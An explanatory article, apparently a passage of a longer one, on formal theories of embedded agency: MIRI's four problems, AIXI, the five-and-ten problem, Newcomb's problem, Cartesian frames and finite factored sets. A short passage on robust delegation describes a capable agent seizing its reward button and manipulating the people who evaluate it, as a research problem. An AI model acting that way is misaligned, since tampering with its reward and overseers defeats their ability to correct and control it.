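# Formalisms developed in answer to the embedded agency problems since 2018

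## The problems posed in 2018

Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they model and act on. In this literature, an agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve a goal, such as a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. The standard mathematical theories of rational choice describe an agent that stands outside its environment and exchanges signals with it. Real agents are always inside their environment. They are smaller than it, are made of the same matter, and can study and alter themselves.

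In *Embedded Agency* (2018), Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, sorted the resulting difficulties into four problems: decision theory, embedded world-models, robust delegation and subsystem alignment. A lightly rewritten paper, *Embedded Agency* (2019), followed early the next year, and the two substantially revised every version in August 2020. The revision kept the four problems and filled in the arguments. According to MIRI's *September 2020 Newsletter* (2020), the additions include discussions of agents that deliberately try random actions, environments that contain predictors, and uncertainty about logic.

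### Dualistic and embedded agents

The first instalment of the series, Demski and Garrabrant's *Embedded Agents*, illustrates the contrast with two characters. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game that he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He can hold every game he might be playing in his mind, and he never has to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

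Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the mathematical version of Alexei. It is an idealised agent that chooses its action at step $k$ by the rule

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{o_k r_k}\dots\max_{a_m}\sum_{o_m r_m}[r_k+\dots+r_m]\sum_{q\,:\,U(q,a_1\dots a_m)=o_1r_1\dots o_mr_m}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from the right. $U$ is a universal Turing machine, a computer that can run any program, and each program $q$ stands for one possible environment. The last sum runs over every program that would respond to the actions $a_1\dots a_m$ with exactly the observations $o$ and rewards $r$ under consideration. Each program has the weight $2^{-\ell(q)}$, where $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits, so a program ten bits longer than another has about a thousandth of the weight. The square bracket adds up the rewards from now until the final step $m$. The alternating maxima and sums mean that at each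 later step the agent takes its best action and averages over the observations and rewards that may follow.

The notation separates the agent from the world, since actions enter $U$ as inputs and no program $q$ computes them. Every $q$ is computable and AIXI is not, so AIXI could not appear inside any environment it considers. Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic. They contrast AIXI with embedded agents, but they also want a theory that explains their second character as well as they feel AIXI explains Alexei.

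Emmy is part of the environment she is trying to improve, and her action is a fact about that environment. She has no function to optimise. Because she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than the ones she does not take.

### Four complications

Emmy's situation departs from Alexei's in four ways, and each suggested one of the four problems.

Emmy has no well-defined inputs and outputs. This raises the problem of **decision theory**, which is how to choose when no function from actions to outcomes is given. Suppose two robots run the same source code, have had the same experiences, and must each decide whether to cooperate with the other. One robot might reason as though it controlled only its own move or as though it controlled both, depending on where it draws the boundary around itself.

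Emmy is also smaller than her world. She can't hold an exact model of it, because that model would have to include an exact model of herself. **Embedded world-models** is the problem of what she should believe instead. Another difficulty is that the model is part of the world and can affect what it describes. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a mapmaker who wants to show the final route of a road under construction. The construction crew reads the map and deliberately builds a different route, so any route the mapmaker draws will be wrong.

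An embedded agent can reason about itself and change itself, so it can build a more capable successor or become one. **Robust delegation** is the problem of how the earlier agent can make sure that the later one still serves its goals. Suppose AIXI's programmers reward it by pressing a button. Seizing the button earns more reward than working out what the programmers want, so a sufficiently capable agent seizes it. Daniel Dewey proposed in 2011 that the agent should score the predicted outcomes of its plans with its present evaluator. A plan to tamper with the evaluator then scores poorly, which removes the motive to tamper. However, if the evaluator learns its values from people, the agent may still have reason to make those people easier to satisfy.

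Finally, Emmy consists of ordinary parts, and some of them may pursue their own goals. **Subsystem alignment** is the problem of preventing this, especially when the parts come from a search that nobody fully understands. In an example from the 2020 text, a search must return a program that only ever prints 1, and a single 0 is a catastrophe. The searcher can judge programs only by watching them run. Among programs of a given length that eventually print a 0, the longest delay before the first 0 grows faster than any computable function of that length, so in the worst case no computable testing schedule is long enough.

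Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating the four complications as separate. For example, an agent can improve itself because it is made of parts. A world much larger than the agent may also contain copies of it, which is one reason its inputs and outputs are not well defined.

### The five-and-ten problem

An agent that cares only about money may take one of two bills, a $5 or a $10. It is hard to specify an agent that knows its own source code and reliably takes the $10.

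The difficulty came up in work on logic-based agents some years before 2018. In *An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, Vladimir Slepnev credits Benja Fallenstein with noticing it and constructs an agent that chooses badly because of a valid but misleading proof. Demski and Garrabrant's version has two short programs, a universe $U$ and an agent $A$. $U$ pays out whatever bill $A$ takes. $A$ searches for proofs of statements of the form "if $A=5$ then $U=x$, and if $A=10$ then $U=y$". If it finds one with $x>y$ it takes the $5, and otherwise it takes the $10.

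The argument uses Löb's theorem from logic, which states that if a system can prove "if $P$ is provable, then $P$ is true", it can prove $P$ itself. In symbols, this is $\square(\square P\to P)\to\square P$, where $\square$ means "it is provable that". Let $P$ be the statement "if $A=5$ then $U=5$, and if $A=10$ then $U=0$".

1. Suppose $P$ is provable. A long enough search finds a proof of it, and since 5 is more than 0, the agent takes the $5.
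2. The universe then pays $5, so the first half of $P$ is true.
3. The agent does not take the $10. In standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows it, so the second half of $P$ is true as well.
4. Hence if $P$ is provable, $P$ is true. The agent can carry out this reasoning itself, because it has both source codes.
5. By Löb's theorem $P$ is provable. The agent finds the proof and takes the $5.

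Everything the agent has proved is true, so more thinking will not correct it. Demski and Garrabrant call this a spurious proof, and they call the general failure a spurious counterfactual. A counterfactual is a statement of what would happen if the agent chose a particular action, whether or not it does.

A reader in the forum thread *Issue with the 5 10 problem* questions step 1, because a statement may be provable without this particular search finding the proof. Tsvi Benson-Tilsen (2014), in *UDT with Known Search Order*, had already worked out what the step requires in a related design, where the agent proves one payoff for each action and takes the highest. That agent must know that its search would reach a proof of "if $A=10$ then $U=0$" before a proof of any other payoff for the $10. If such steps were always available, the agent could prove by the same route that it takes the $10,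 and its logic would contradict itself, so the failure depends on a specific piece of self-knowledge. Demski and Garrabrant concede that their own program is also lopsided, since a proof triggers the $5 and the $10 is only the default. An agent that tries short proofs first and acts on whichever it finds takes the $10 here, but in a more convoluted universe with the same payoffs, the shortest proof is again spurious.

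Several repairs work up to a point. In Vladimir Nesov's repair, known as "playing chicken with the universe", the agent first looks for a proof that it will not take some action, and immediately takes that action if it finds one. A sound proof system therefore never contains such a proof, which blocks the spurious proofs that depend on it. Benson-Tilsen showed that, for his class of agents, only an equivalent search order guarantees the best action. He did not much like the result, because the agent sabotages its own self-knowledge and might delete the rule if it could rewrite itself. Fallenstein (2013) observed in *The 5-and-10 problem and the tiling agents formalism* that an agent avoids the problem if it accepts any action that provably reaches a fixed goal, because it never evaluates the actions it rejects. The problem remains for an agent that compares a fallback with an alternative.

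Probabilities do not solve the problem either. If an agent is certain that it will not take action $A$, then $P(B|A)=P(B\wedge A)/P(A)=0/0$, which is undefined. A little uncertainty makes the fraction defined but does not make the result sensible. If only a cosmic ray striking its circuits could make the agent turn right, it will expect to be insane if it turns right. Forcing the agent to try each action occasionally and unpredictably gives it real data, but only about what happens when it acts unpredictably. For example, a would-be security guard whose employer can read his source code might get away with a random theft, but would lose the job if he had a policy of stealing.

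The example matters because people take the $10 without trouble, yet nobody could say, even for a case this simple, what human reasoning does that the formal agent's does not. Demski and Garrabrant do not predict that advanced machines will pick up the wrong bill.

### Newcomb's problem

The guard's employer is a predictor, and predictors raise a separate problem. Robert Nozick published the standard example, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take either the opaque box alone or both. A very reliable predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, or left it empty if it predicted that the agent would take both.

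If the predictor is right 99% of the time, agents who take one box average $990,000 and agents who take both average $11,000. But the contents are already fixed when the agent chooses, so taking both boxes yields $1,000 more whatever they contain. Causal decision theory counts only what an action physically causes and recommends taking both boxes, while evidential decision theory treats the action as evidence about the contents and recommends taking one. Benson-Tilsen describes such scenarios as ones where the environment may depend on the logical fact of what the agent decides, as well as on events the agent physically causes.

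Updateless decision theory, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, was the favoured answer at MIRI. The agent follows whichever policy would have looked best before it observed anything. A card game from the 2020 text illustrates the advantage. Alice draws a high or a low card and may show it to Bob. Bob then states his probability $p$ that it is high, and Alice loses $p^2$ dollars. If her card is low, she can show it and lose nothing. But if her policy is to show low cards, Bob can infer that a hidden card is high, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a high card, or 50 cents on average. If she never shows her card, Bob stays at $p=1/2$ and she loses 25 cents every time. An updateless Alice therefore hides even a low card. But this approach assumes that her earlier self could foresee every situation that might arise, which an agent smaller than its world cannot do.

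### Realizability and regret

A Bayesian reasoner starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis, and shifts probability towards the hypotheses that predict well. An embedded agent generally cannot rely on realizability, the assumption that the true world is among these hypotheses and has nonzero prior probability.

One guarantee holds even without realizability. If hypothesis $h$ has prior probability $\pi(h)$, the reasoner gives any evidence $e$ at least the probability $\pi(h)\cdot h(e)$, so its total logarithmic loss exceeds that of $h$ by at most $\log(1/\pi(h))$. For a hypothesis with a prior of 1/1024, the difference is at most ten bits, however long the data run. But the reasoner's beliefs may never converge. Suppose a coin is fair, and the only two hypotheses are that it lands heads two-thirds of the time and that it does so one-third of the time. Each head doubles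 the odds on the first and each tail halves them, so the odds follow a random walk, and the reasoner swings forever between near-certainty in one hypothesis and near-certainty in the other. Demski and Garrabrant add that probabilities may be badly calibrated and that the reasoner may misidentify causes. For AIXI, the bound covers only predictions, and the known optimality results for its actions all assume realizability.

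Regret measures such shortfalls for actions. It is the gap between what a learner earns and what the best policy in some comparison class $\Pi$ would have earned over the same $T$ steps:

$$\text{Regret}(T)=\max_{\pi\in\Pi}\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]-\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big]$$

If one slot machine pays $1 a round on average and another pays 50 cents, a learner that plays the worse machine for 100 of 1,000 rounds has a regret of $50. When regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, $T$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Regret depends on a counterfactual, namely what another policy would have earned, so defining it raises some of the same difficulties as the five-and-ten problem.

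Researchers also use two notions from probability theory to define where one thing ends and another begins. Two variables are conditionally independent given a third if, once the third is known, learning one gives no further information about the other. For example, wet shoes in one house are evidence of wet shoes next door, but much weaker evidence for someone who already knows whether it rained. Mutual information measures, in bits, how much learning one variable reduces uncertainty about another. It is zero when the two are independent, and one bit when both record the same toss of a fair coin.

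### What was already at hand

Two tools from before 2018 are directly relevant to these problems. Logical induction, which Garrabrant and four colleagues published in 2016, gives computable probabilities to mathematical statements. The only requirement is that bets based on quickly computable reasoning cannot exploit these probabilities. Reflective oracles, from 2015 work by Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano, let agents reason about agents of their own kind. The oracles randomise their answers wherever a definite answer would be contradictory.

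Such tools need careful judging because a decision problem on paper already divides the world into an agent and everything else. Demski and Garrabrant write that anyone who asks which agent would do well in such a problem has done "most of the work" before the theory starts. A formalism may therefore remove a faulty assumption, move it elsewhere, or leave it in place, and it can treat different assumptions differently. Reflective oracles remove the need to treat other agents as a special kind of object, but still assume unlimited computing power. A fix raised in the forum discussion *Thoughts on the 5-10 Problem* moves an assumption. It blocks the spurious proof by leaving the agent's source code out of the proof system's axioms, and the agent then takes the $10. A commenter there pointed out that this choice of axioms again separates the agent from the rest of the world.

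## Cartesian frames: the agent as one way of dividing possible worlds

A Cartesian frame divides a set of possible worlds between an agent's choices and the state of everything else. Scott Garrabrant introduced the idea in a series of twelve posts in October and November 2020. In the first, *Introduction to Cartesian Frames* (2020), he objects that traditional models of agency are dualistic and assume a single way of dividing the world into variables.

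Garrabrant starts with a set of possible worlds and adds an agent's point of view. The boundary around the agent is then part of the description, and many boundaries can be drawn for the same worlds. He treats the dualistic picture as a useful approximation with known limits, and he hopes frames will replace the standard model built on it.

### The definition

Let $W$ be a set of possible worlds. A Cartesian frame over $W$ is a triple $C=(A,E,\cdot)$, where $A$ is the set of the agent's options, $E$ is the set of possible states of the environment, and $\cdot$ is a function that maps each pair of an option and a state to a world. A small frame can be written as a matrix, with options as rows, states of the environment as columns, and the resulting worlds as entries.

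The two robots from 2018 that run the same code give a simple example. Write $cd$ for the world in which this robot cooperates and the other defects, and so on. Here are two frames over the same four worlds:

$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & c & d\\ \hline c & cc & cd\\ d & dc & dd\end{array}\qquad\qquad\begin{array}{c|c} & \ast\\ \hline c & cc\\ d & dd\end{array}$$

In the left frame, the other robot is part of the environment. In the right frame, the agent is the program that both robots run, and the environment has only one state. Both frames are valid, and the theory gives no reason to prefer one over the other.

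Garrabrant describes each row as a way the agent can choose to be, rather than as an action. A row may be a whole policy, such as pressing a button every day for five years. The matrix resembles the payoff table of a game, but its entries are worlds instead of payoffs. A payoff table omits who moved first and what each player knew at the time. Garrabrant wants to recover such facts from the pattern of entries alone. He compares this to the work of Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who showed how to infer causal diagrams from a table of probabilities.

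### Control and observation

An event is a set of worlds $S$, such as all the worlds in which it rains. The agent can *ensure* $S$ if some row lies entirely inside $S$, and can *prevent* $S$ if some row lies entirely outside it:

$$\text{Ensure}(C)=\{S\subseteq W:\exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E,\ a\cdot e\in S\}$$

$$\text{Prevent}(C)=\{S\subseteq W:\exists a\in A\ \forall e\in E,\ a\cdot e\notin S\}$$

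An event is *controllable* if the agent can both ensure it and prevent it. In the left-hand robot frame, the agent can prevent mutual cooperation by defecting but cannot ensure it. In the right-hand frame, mutual cooperation is controllable.

These definitions replace outputs. Garrabrant points out that they make it less important to decide whether a speaker's output is the mouth movements or the words, since a speaker may be able to force facts about either.

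Observation takes the place of inputs, and Garrabrant also defines it through choice. An agent can observe something if it can make its choices depend on it. An event $S$ is *observable* if, for any two options $a_0$ and $a_1$, the agent also has an option that amounts to "if $S$, do $a_0$, and otherwise do $a_1$". Formally, there must be an option $a$ such that, for every $e$, the world $a\cdot e$ equals $a_0\cdot e$ if $a\cdot e$ is in $S$, and $a_1\cdot e$ if it is not.

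### The umbrella in three versions

Garrabrant's main example is an agent that can carry an umbrella ($u$) or not ($n$), in rain ($r$) or sun ($s$). In the world $ur$, the agent carries the umbrella and it rains. In the first version, the agent can't see the weather. In the second it can, which adds two options: carrying the umbrella exactly when it rains, and carrying it exactly when the sun shines. The third version adds a meteor ($m$) that hits the earth before the agent is born.

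$$\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & nr & ns\end{array}\qquad\begin{array}{c|cc} & r & s\\ \hline u & ur & us\\ n & nr & ns\\ u\leftrightarrow r & ur & ns\\ u\leftrightarrow s & nr & us\end{array}\qquad\begin{array}{c|ccc} & r & s & m\\ \hline u & ur & us & m\\ n & nr & ns & m\\ u\leftrightarrow r & ur & ns & m\\ u\leftrightarrow s & nr & us & m\end{array}$$

The table lists the results. It omits the empty event and the event that contains every world, which are observable in every frame.

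| Version | Controllable events | Observable events |
|---|---|---|
| Weather unseen | Umbrella $\{ur,us\}$; no umbrella $\{nr,ns\}$ | None |
| Weather seen | The same two; umbrella matches rain $\{ur,ns\}$; umbrella matches sun $\{nr,us\}$ | Rain $\{ur,nr\}$; sun $\{us,ns\}$ |
| Weather seen, possible meteor | None | Rain; sun; meteor $\{m\}$; any combination of these |

In the first version, every world in row $u$ is in the umbrella event and no world in row $n$ is, so the agent controls whether it has an umbrella. It does not observe rain, because no row has $ur$ followed by $ns$.

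The second version contains that row. An agent could have $u$ and $n$ as its basic actions and build the two new rows, "match the rain" and "match the sun", as policies from them, or it could have the new rows as its basic actions and build $u$ and $n$ from those. The matrix is the same in both cases, and Garrabrant considers this neutrality part of the point.

Adding the meteor removes all control. Every row now contains $m$, so any event the agent can ensure must include $m$, and any event it can prevent must exclude $m$. No event can do both. The agent can still ensure that it has an umbrella if no meteor strikes, which is the event $\{ur,us,m\}$. Deleting the meteor column, an operation called *assuming*, restores the four controllable events of the second version.

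The agent also counts as observing the meteor, even though the agent never exists in the world with the meteor. All its options lead to the same result there, so each trivially matches every other. Garrabrant accepts this as an odd feature of the definition.

### Why no event is both controllable and observable

In all three versions, no event appears in both columns of the table. This holds in every frame whose environment has at least one state.

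1. Suppose the agent both controls and observes $S$, and pick any column of the matrix.
2. Because the agent can ensure $S$, some option $a_1$ gives a world inside $S$ in that column. Because it can prevent $S$, some option $a_0$ gives a world outside $S$ in the same column.
3. Because the agent observes $S$, it has an option that copies $a_0$ whenever the result is in $S$ and copies $a_1$ whenever the result is not.
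4. If this option's result in the chosen column is inside $S$, it equals the result of $a_0$, which is outside $S$. If the result is outside $S$, it equals the result of $a_1$, which is inside. Both cases are contradictions.

More options would not help, since the conditional policy would be impossible even in principle. It resembles the sentence "this sentence is false".

By the same argument, the environment alone must settle whether an observable event occurs, so each column lies wholly inside the event or wholly outside it. This condition isn't sufficient for observability, because in the first umbrella frame the environment settles the weather and the agent still can't respond to it. It also follows that if the agent can both observe and ensure an event, the event is inevitable, meaning that every world in the matrix belongs to it.

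The definitions of control and observation give strange-sounding results in extreme cases. A bystander with only one option observes everything and controls nothing. An agent that can pick any of the four weather-and-umbrella worlds, with no contribution from the environment, controls 14 of the 16 possible events and observes only the two trivial ones. Someone might well describe the first agent as blind and the second as all-knowing. Garrabrant replies that the theory is about choices, so its closest thing to an input is whatever a choice can depend on. With only one option, the bystander satisfies this definition trivially. The definition is reasonable for studying policies, but it captures only part of what people ordinarily mean by knowledge.

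### Coarser worlds

A frame can describe the world in more or less detail. If a function $p$ maps detailed worlds $W$ to coarser worlds $V$, replacing every entry $w$ in the matrix with $p(w)$ gives a less detailed frame.

Garrabrant wrote an account of the theory for philosophers with Daniel Herrmann and Josiah Lopez-Wild of the University of California, Irvine. In it, Garrabrant, Herrmann and Lopez-Wild (2021), in *Cartesian Frames*, use the example of someone who may ask for chocolate or not. There is always a fruit, either an apple or an orange, and there may be chocolate too. The detailed frame has four columns, one for each combination. Suppose a coarser description records only how much the person enjoys the snack, with 2 for either fruit and 3 for chocolate. The columns for apples and oranges become identical, and the frame shrinks:

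$$\begin{pmatrix}2&2&3&3\\2&2&2&2\end{pmatrix}\simeq\begin{pmatrix}2&3\\2&2\end{pmatrix}$$

The symbol $\simeq$ stands for *biextensional equivalence*. Two frames are equivalent if removing duplicate rows and columns makes them identical up to relabelling. Two options that always lead to the same world therefore count as the same option for the agent's purposes.

Garrabrant and colleagues connect this to a problem that the statistician Leonard Savage raised about "small worlds". People make decisions using simplified descriptions, and the best act in a simplified description is not guaranteed to be the best in a fuller one. Frames make it possible to state exactly how the two descriptions are related, but they do not provide that guarantee.

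What an agent can observe also depends on how detailed the description of the worlds is. Suppose the umbrella worlds also record whether the agent looked out of the window, and that it looks only when it follows one of the two weather-dependent policies. When it rains, the option "umbrella exactly when it rains" no longer leads to the same world as plain "umbrella", because the agent looks in one and not in the other. So rain is observable in the coarser frame but not in the detailed one. Garrabrant makes the same point with a machine that must output whether a number is prime. Primality is observable if the description leaves out whether the machine gets hot, but not if it includes this.

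Suppose worlds are described in such fine detail that every combination of option and environment leads to a different world. An option that gives the same world as $a_0$ in even one environment must then be $a_0$, so an agent with two or more options can observe only trivial events. One reader of the series objected that the microscopic laws of physics never merge two distinct states into one, so a frame with interesting structure cannot be about the actual microphysical world. The calculation supports the objection about observation, since in this theory such an agent can observe a nontrivial event only if the description of worlds leaves out some detail.

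### Comparing and combining agents

A *morphism* is a map from one frame to another. From $C=(A,E,\cdot)$ to $D=(B,F,\star)$, it consists of a function $g$ from $A$ to $B$ and a function $h$ from $F$ back to $E$, such that for every $a$ in $A$ and $f$ in $F$

$$a\cdot h(f)=g(a)\star f$$

A morphism from one frame to another maps the first agent's options to the second agent's options, and the second environment's states to the first environment's states. Pairing an option of the first agent with a translated state must lead to the same world as pairing the translated option with the original state. Roughly speaking, if a morphism exists, the second agent can do at least what the first can. In an example from the 2021 paper, a driver can take a seaside road, worth 1, 5 or 7 to her in rain, cloud or sun, or a highway that is always worth 5. She then discovers a country road that is always worth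 6. A morphism from the old frame to the new one maps each road and each kind of weather to itself. No morphism exists in the other direction, because no outcome in the old frame is worth 6.

Morphisms can be used to define ways of combining agents. Rob Bensinger collected the formulas in *Cartesian frames definitions* (2020). In the *sum* $C\oplus D$, the agent can choose any option of either original agent, and the environment specifies a state for each original frame. In the *product* $C\,\&\,D$, the environment determines which of the two situations arises, and the agent has a response for each. The second umbrella frame is a product of two frames, the choice of $u$ or $n$ in the rain and the same choice in the sun. It has four rows because there are two possible responses to each kind of weather. Products also give another definition of observation, by which an agent observes $S$ exactly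 when its frame is equivalent to a product of one frame whose worlds are all inside $S$ and one whose worlds are all outside.

The *tensor* $C\otimes D$ represents the agents of $C$ and $D$ acting as a team. Each of its options combines one option from each member. Its environment states are the morphisms from $C$ to $D^*$, which is $D$ with the agent and the environment swapped. In each state, either member can therefore treat the other as part of its environment, and both views give the same world.

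This can produce unintended environment states. Suppose two guards can each press an alarm button, and the worlds record only whether the alarm sounds. Solving the morphism equation gives two environment states for the team. In one, the alarm sounds if either guard presses. In the other, it sounds whatever they do. Because of the second state, the team can't ensure silence, although two real guards with the only two buttons could. Garrabrant calls such states *spurious environments*. He defines a *sub-tensor*, which may drop some of these states as long as each member's original frame can still be recovered from what is left. If the worlds also record who pressed, the equation has only one solution and the problem disappears.

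### Agents inside agents

Standard game theory cannot represent one agent that overlaps with another. In the theory of frames, $C$ is a *subagent* of $D$ if $C$'s agent is playing a game whose possible results are $D$'s options. In the 2021 paper's example of a corporation, a personal assistant may be a subagent of the sales department and of the whole company, but not of the finance department.

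Let $D=(B,F,\star)$, and let $Z$ be a frame whose entries are $D$'s options instead of worlds. The rows $x$ of $Z$ are the member's choices, and the columns $y$ are the choices of the rest of the team. The member's frame has rows $x$ and columns $(y,f)$, with $f\in F$, and its entries are $(x\diamond y)\star f$, where $x\diamond y$ is the option the team takes. $C$ is a subagent of $D$ if, for some $Z$, the member's frame is equivalent to $C$.

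The definition covers two familiar relationships:

- An **additive subagent** faces the same environment with fewer options. The driver becomes one if she promises not to take the country road. A person after making a commitment is in this sense a subagent of the same person before it.
- A **multiplicative subagent** is a member of a team that can still carry out all of its joint options. From the member's point of view, the other members are part of the environment. Moving part of an agent's choice into the environment in this way is called *externalizing*, and the reverse is *internalizing*.

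Garrabrant and colleagues prove that every subagent relationship combines a commitment with membership in a team. The commitment restricts $D$ to the options that appear somewhere in $Z$, and the subagent is then treated as a member of a team that has exactly those options.

This is relevant to subsystem alignment, the problem of parts that pursue goals of their own. The authors suggest asking how well a group can function when some members have different values, and which members matter most. Frames provide the vocabulary for these questions but don't yet answer them, because a frame doesn't represent what anyone wants.

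### How time emerges

A Cartesian frame does not explicitly represent time. But an agent can observe only what it does not control, which suggests an order in which observable facts come before controllable ones.

Garrabrant gives the example of two players, Yosef and Zoe, who write a three-digit binary number. Yosef picks the first digit, Zoe the second and Yosef the third. Zoe has four policies: write 0, write 1, copy the first digit or reverse it. Yosef has eight, because he picks one of two first digits and one of four rules for choosing the third digit based on the second. In his $8\times4$ frame, the second digit is not observable, because his first digit can't depend on it.

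Externalizing the first digit splits Yosef's eight policies into two groups of four, according to their first digit. The choice of group moves into the environment, and each option for the remaining agent specifies one policy from each group, which gives $4\times4=16$ options. After duplicate columns are removed, the environment has four states, one for each combination of the first two digits. Both digits are now observable, including the first, which Yosef used to control.

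A moment in time is a partition of the worlds, with two worlds in the same group if their histories agree up to that moment. Later moments give finer partitions. An event is observable *after* a given time if it is observable once everything up to that time has been externalized. Garrabrant proves that as time passes, the agent never gains controllable events or loses observable ones. Each later agent is a multiplicative subagent of the earlier ones.

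Someone still has to supply the partitions, and in this example that person already knows the order of play. Garrabrant thought he had only begun to explore the subject. His next formalism, finite factored sets, is mainly about time, and he later used it to restate frames.

### Chu spaces and checked proofs

Cartesian frames are the same objects as Chu spaces, an existing mathematical structure that generalises matrices, algebras and partial orders. Mathematicians usually study Chu spaces through category theory, which describes objects by the maps between them. The operations on frames also correspond closely to those of linear logic, a system of logic in which a proof can't freely reuse its assumptions. Garrabrant contributed the interpretation in terms of agents and the questions it raises.

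One reader set out to formalise the results in higher-order logic, so that a computer could check every step of the proofs, and found that no set of worlds $W$ can contain every frame over itself as distinct elements. Each subset of $W$ could be the agent of a different frame, and by Cantor's theorem a set always has more subsets than elements. The reader considered restricting the theory to finite frames, and Garrabrant replied that little would be lost, since he had mostly imagined finite cases. Another reader noticed that the introductory post lists the wrong preventable events for its all-powerful agent, though no theorem depends on the mistake.

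### What the theory leaves out

The theory takes free choice, which Garrabrant calls the "most fundamental building block", as given and does not derive it from anything physical. Frames therefore do not solve the five-and-ten problem. In a frame for that problem, the row for the $10 bill contains the world in which the agent takes it, so the matrix already includes the counterfactual that the agent in the original problem could not work out.

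In Newcomb's problem, whether the agent controls the contents of the opaque box depends on the choice of frame. Garrabrant and colleagues use two rows, for taking one box or both, and two columns, for whether the opaque box contains money, so the agent has no control over the contents. If the predictor is perfect, one could also write a frame with a single column, in which the agent controls the contents because taking one box leads to a full opaque box and taking both leads to an empty one. Causal decision theorists would presumably insist on the first frame, and those who take one box might prefer the second. The theory can describe both precisely, but it doesn't determine which is right.

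Garrabrant describes Cartesian frames as "a calculus of what the agent could do", not what the agent will or should do. Utilities might be added later. The 2021 paper also lists probability as unfinished work, since a frame cannot express expected utility maximisation without probabilities over the environment.

The theory also gives no way to find agents in the world. Any function from two sets to a set of worlds is a frame, so someone could write one in which the atmosphere "chooses" whether to trap sunlight and the ice sheets "choose" whether to melt. The definitions of control and observation would still apply. Because the theory treats the boundary as a way of looking at the world, a frame is not evidence that anything in the world is an agent. Some later work on boundaries tries to locate them in the flow of information instead.

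Garrabrant regarded logical uncertainty as a major open problem for frames. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about facts that follow from what one already knows, such as whether a very large number is prime. A frame needs a set of possible worlds from the start, and it is unclear what it would mean for a false mathematical statement to be true in one of them.

The difficulty is sharpest when an agent receives a proof of what it is about to do and must then decide. The theorem on control and observation implies that an agent that controls its action can't also observe which action it will take, so the proof can't be an ordinary input. Garrabrant suspected that the decision about how to respond to such a proof comes before the proof in some "logical time", but he had no definition of logical time.

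## Finite factored sets: time and observation without given variables

A finite factored set is a finite set of possibilities together with a way of viewing it as a product of independent factors. Garrabrant introduced the idea in 2021, partly because Cartesian frames could describe time only when given a sequence of moments. In *Finite Factored Sets with Scott Garrabrant*, he told the podcast host Daniel Filan that he had asked what the finished work on frames was missing and set out to derive time instead of assuming it.

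Another motive came from decision theory. An agent predicts the outcome of its actions, the prediction influences its choice, and the choice influences the outcome. Treating the prediction and the outcome as one variable creates a causal loop. Garrabrant suspected that many such loops come from confusing a variable with a less detailed copy of itself, and he wanted a theory of time that could include both the variable and the copy.

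The best-known theory of this kind is Pearl's method for inferring causal diagrams from probabilities. These diagrams, also called causal graphs, have variables as nodes, arrows from causes to effects, and no loops. The method must start from a list of variables, and Garrabrant (2021), in *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, objects that its conclusions depend heavily on that list. For example, a doctor who misidentifies a symptom may reason from the wrong variables. One could instead start from every variable definable on the possibilities, but many of these are functions of one another, and Pearl's basic method cannot infer time among variables related in this way.

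### Partitions and factorizations

A *partition* of a set $S$ divides it into non-empty, non-overlapping parts. It corresponds to a question about an element of $S$, with one part for each answer. Partitions serve as the variables in this theory, and two variables that carry the same information are the same partition. It therefore makes no sense to ask which of two identical copies a third variable depends on.

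A *factorization* of $S$ is a set $B$ of partitions of $S$, called *factors*, such that choosing one part from each factor always picks out exactly one element of $S$. No factor may have only one part. For example, the partitions of a chessboard's 64 squares into rows and into columns form a factorization. A finite factored set is a pair $F=(S,B)$, where $S$ is a finite set and $B$ is a factorization of $S$.

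The set $\{0,1,2,3\}$ has four factorizations:

- $\{\{0\},\{1\},\{2\},\{3\}\}$ alone, which asks which number it is
- $\{\{0,1\},\{2,3\}\}$ and $\{\{0,2\},\{1,3\}\}$, which ask whether it is small or large, and even or odd
- $\{\{0,1\},\{2,3\}\}$ and $\{\{0,3\},\{1,2\}\}$, which ask whether it is small or large, and outer or inner
- $\{\{0,2\},\{1,3\}\}$ and $\{\{0,3\},\{1,2\}\}$, which ask whether it is even or odd, and outer or inner

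The numbers of parts in the factors multiply to the size of $S$, so a set with a prime number of elements has only the one-factor factorization. A set of six elements has 61 factorizations, and a set of sixteen has more than 181 billion. Garrabrant was surprised that the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences did not list these counts, and he added them in April 2021.

### History, orthogonality and time

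The *history* of a partition $X$, written $h(X)$, is the smallest set of factors that fixes the value of $X$. More exactly, it is the smallest $H\subseteq B$ such that any two elements of $S$ that agree on every factor in $H$ also lie in the same part of $X$. Two further definitions follow from it:

- $X$ and $Y$ are *orthogonal* if their histories have no factor in common: $h(X)\cap h(Y)=\varnothing$.
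- $X$ is *before* $Y$ if its history is contained in $Y$'s: $h(X)\subseteq h(Y)$. It is *strictly* before $Y$ if $Y$'s history also contains something more.

In binary, the four numbers are 00, 01, 10 and 11. Let $X$ be the first bit, $Y$ the second, and $V$ whether the two match. These are the small-or-large, even-or-odd and outer-or-inner partitions. Each factorization gives the two bits a different relation in time.

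| Factors | $h(X)$ | $h(Y)$ | Relation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $X$ and $Y$ | $\{X\}$ | $\{Y\}$ | Orthogonal |
| $X$ and $V$ | $\{X\}$ | $\{X,V\}$ | First bit strictly before second |
| $Y$ and $V$ | $\{Y,V\}$ | $\{Y\}$ | Second bit strictly before first |
| The number itself | The single factor | The single factor | Each before the other, neither strictly |

In the second row, the first bit and the match are basic, and the second bit is worked out from both. Time in this theory therefore depends on how the set of outcomes is factored.

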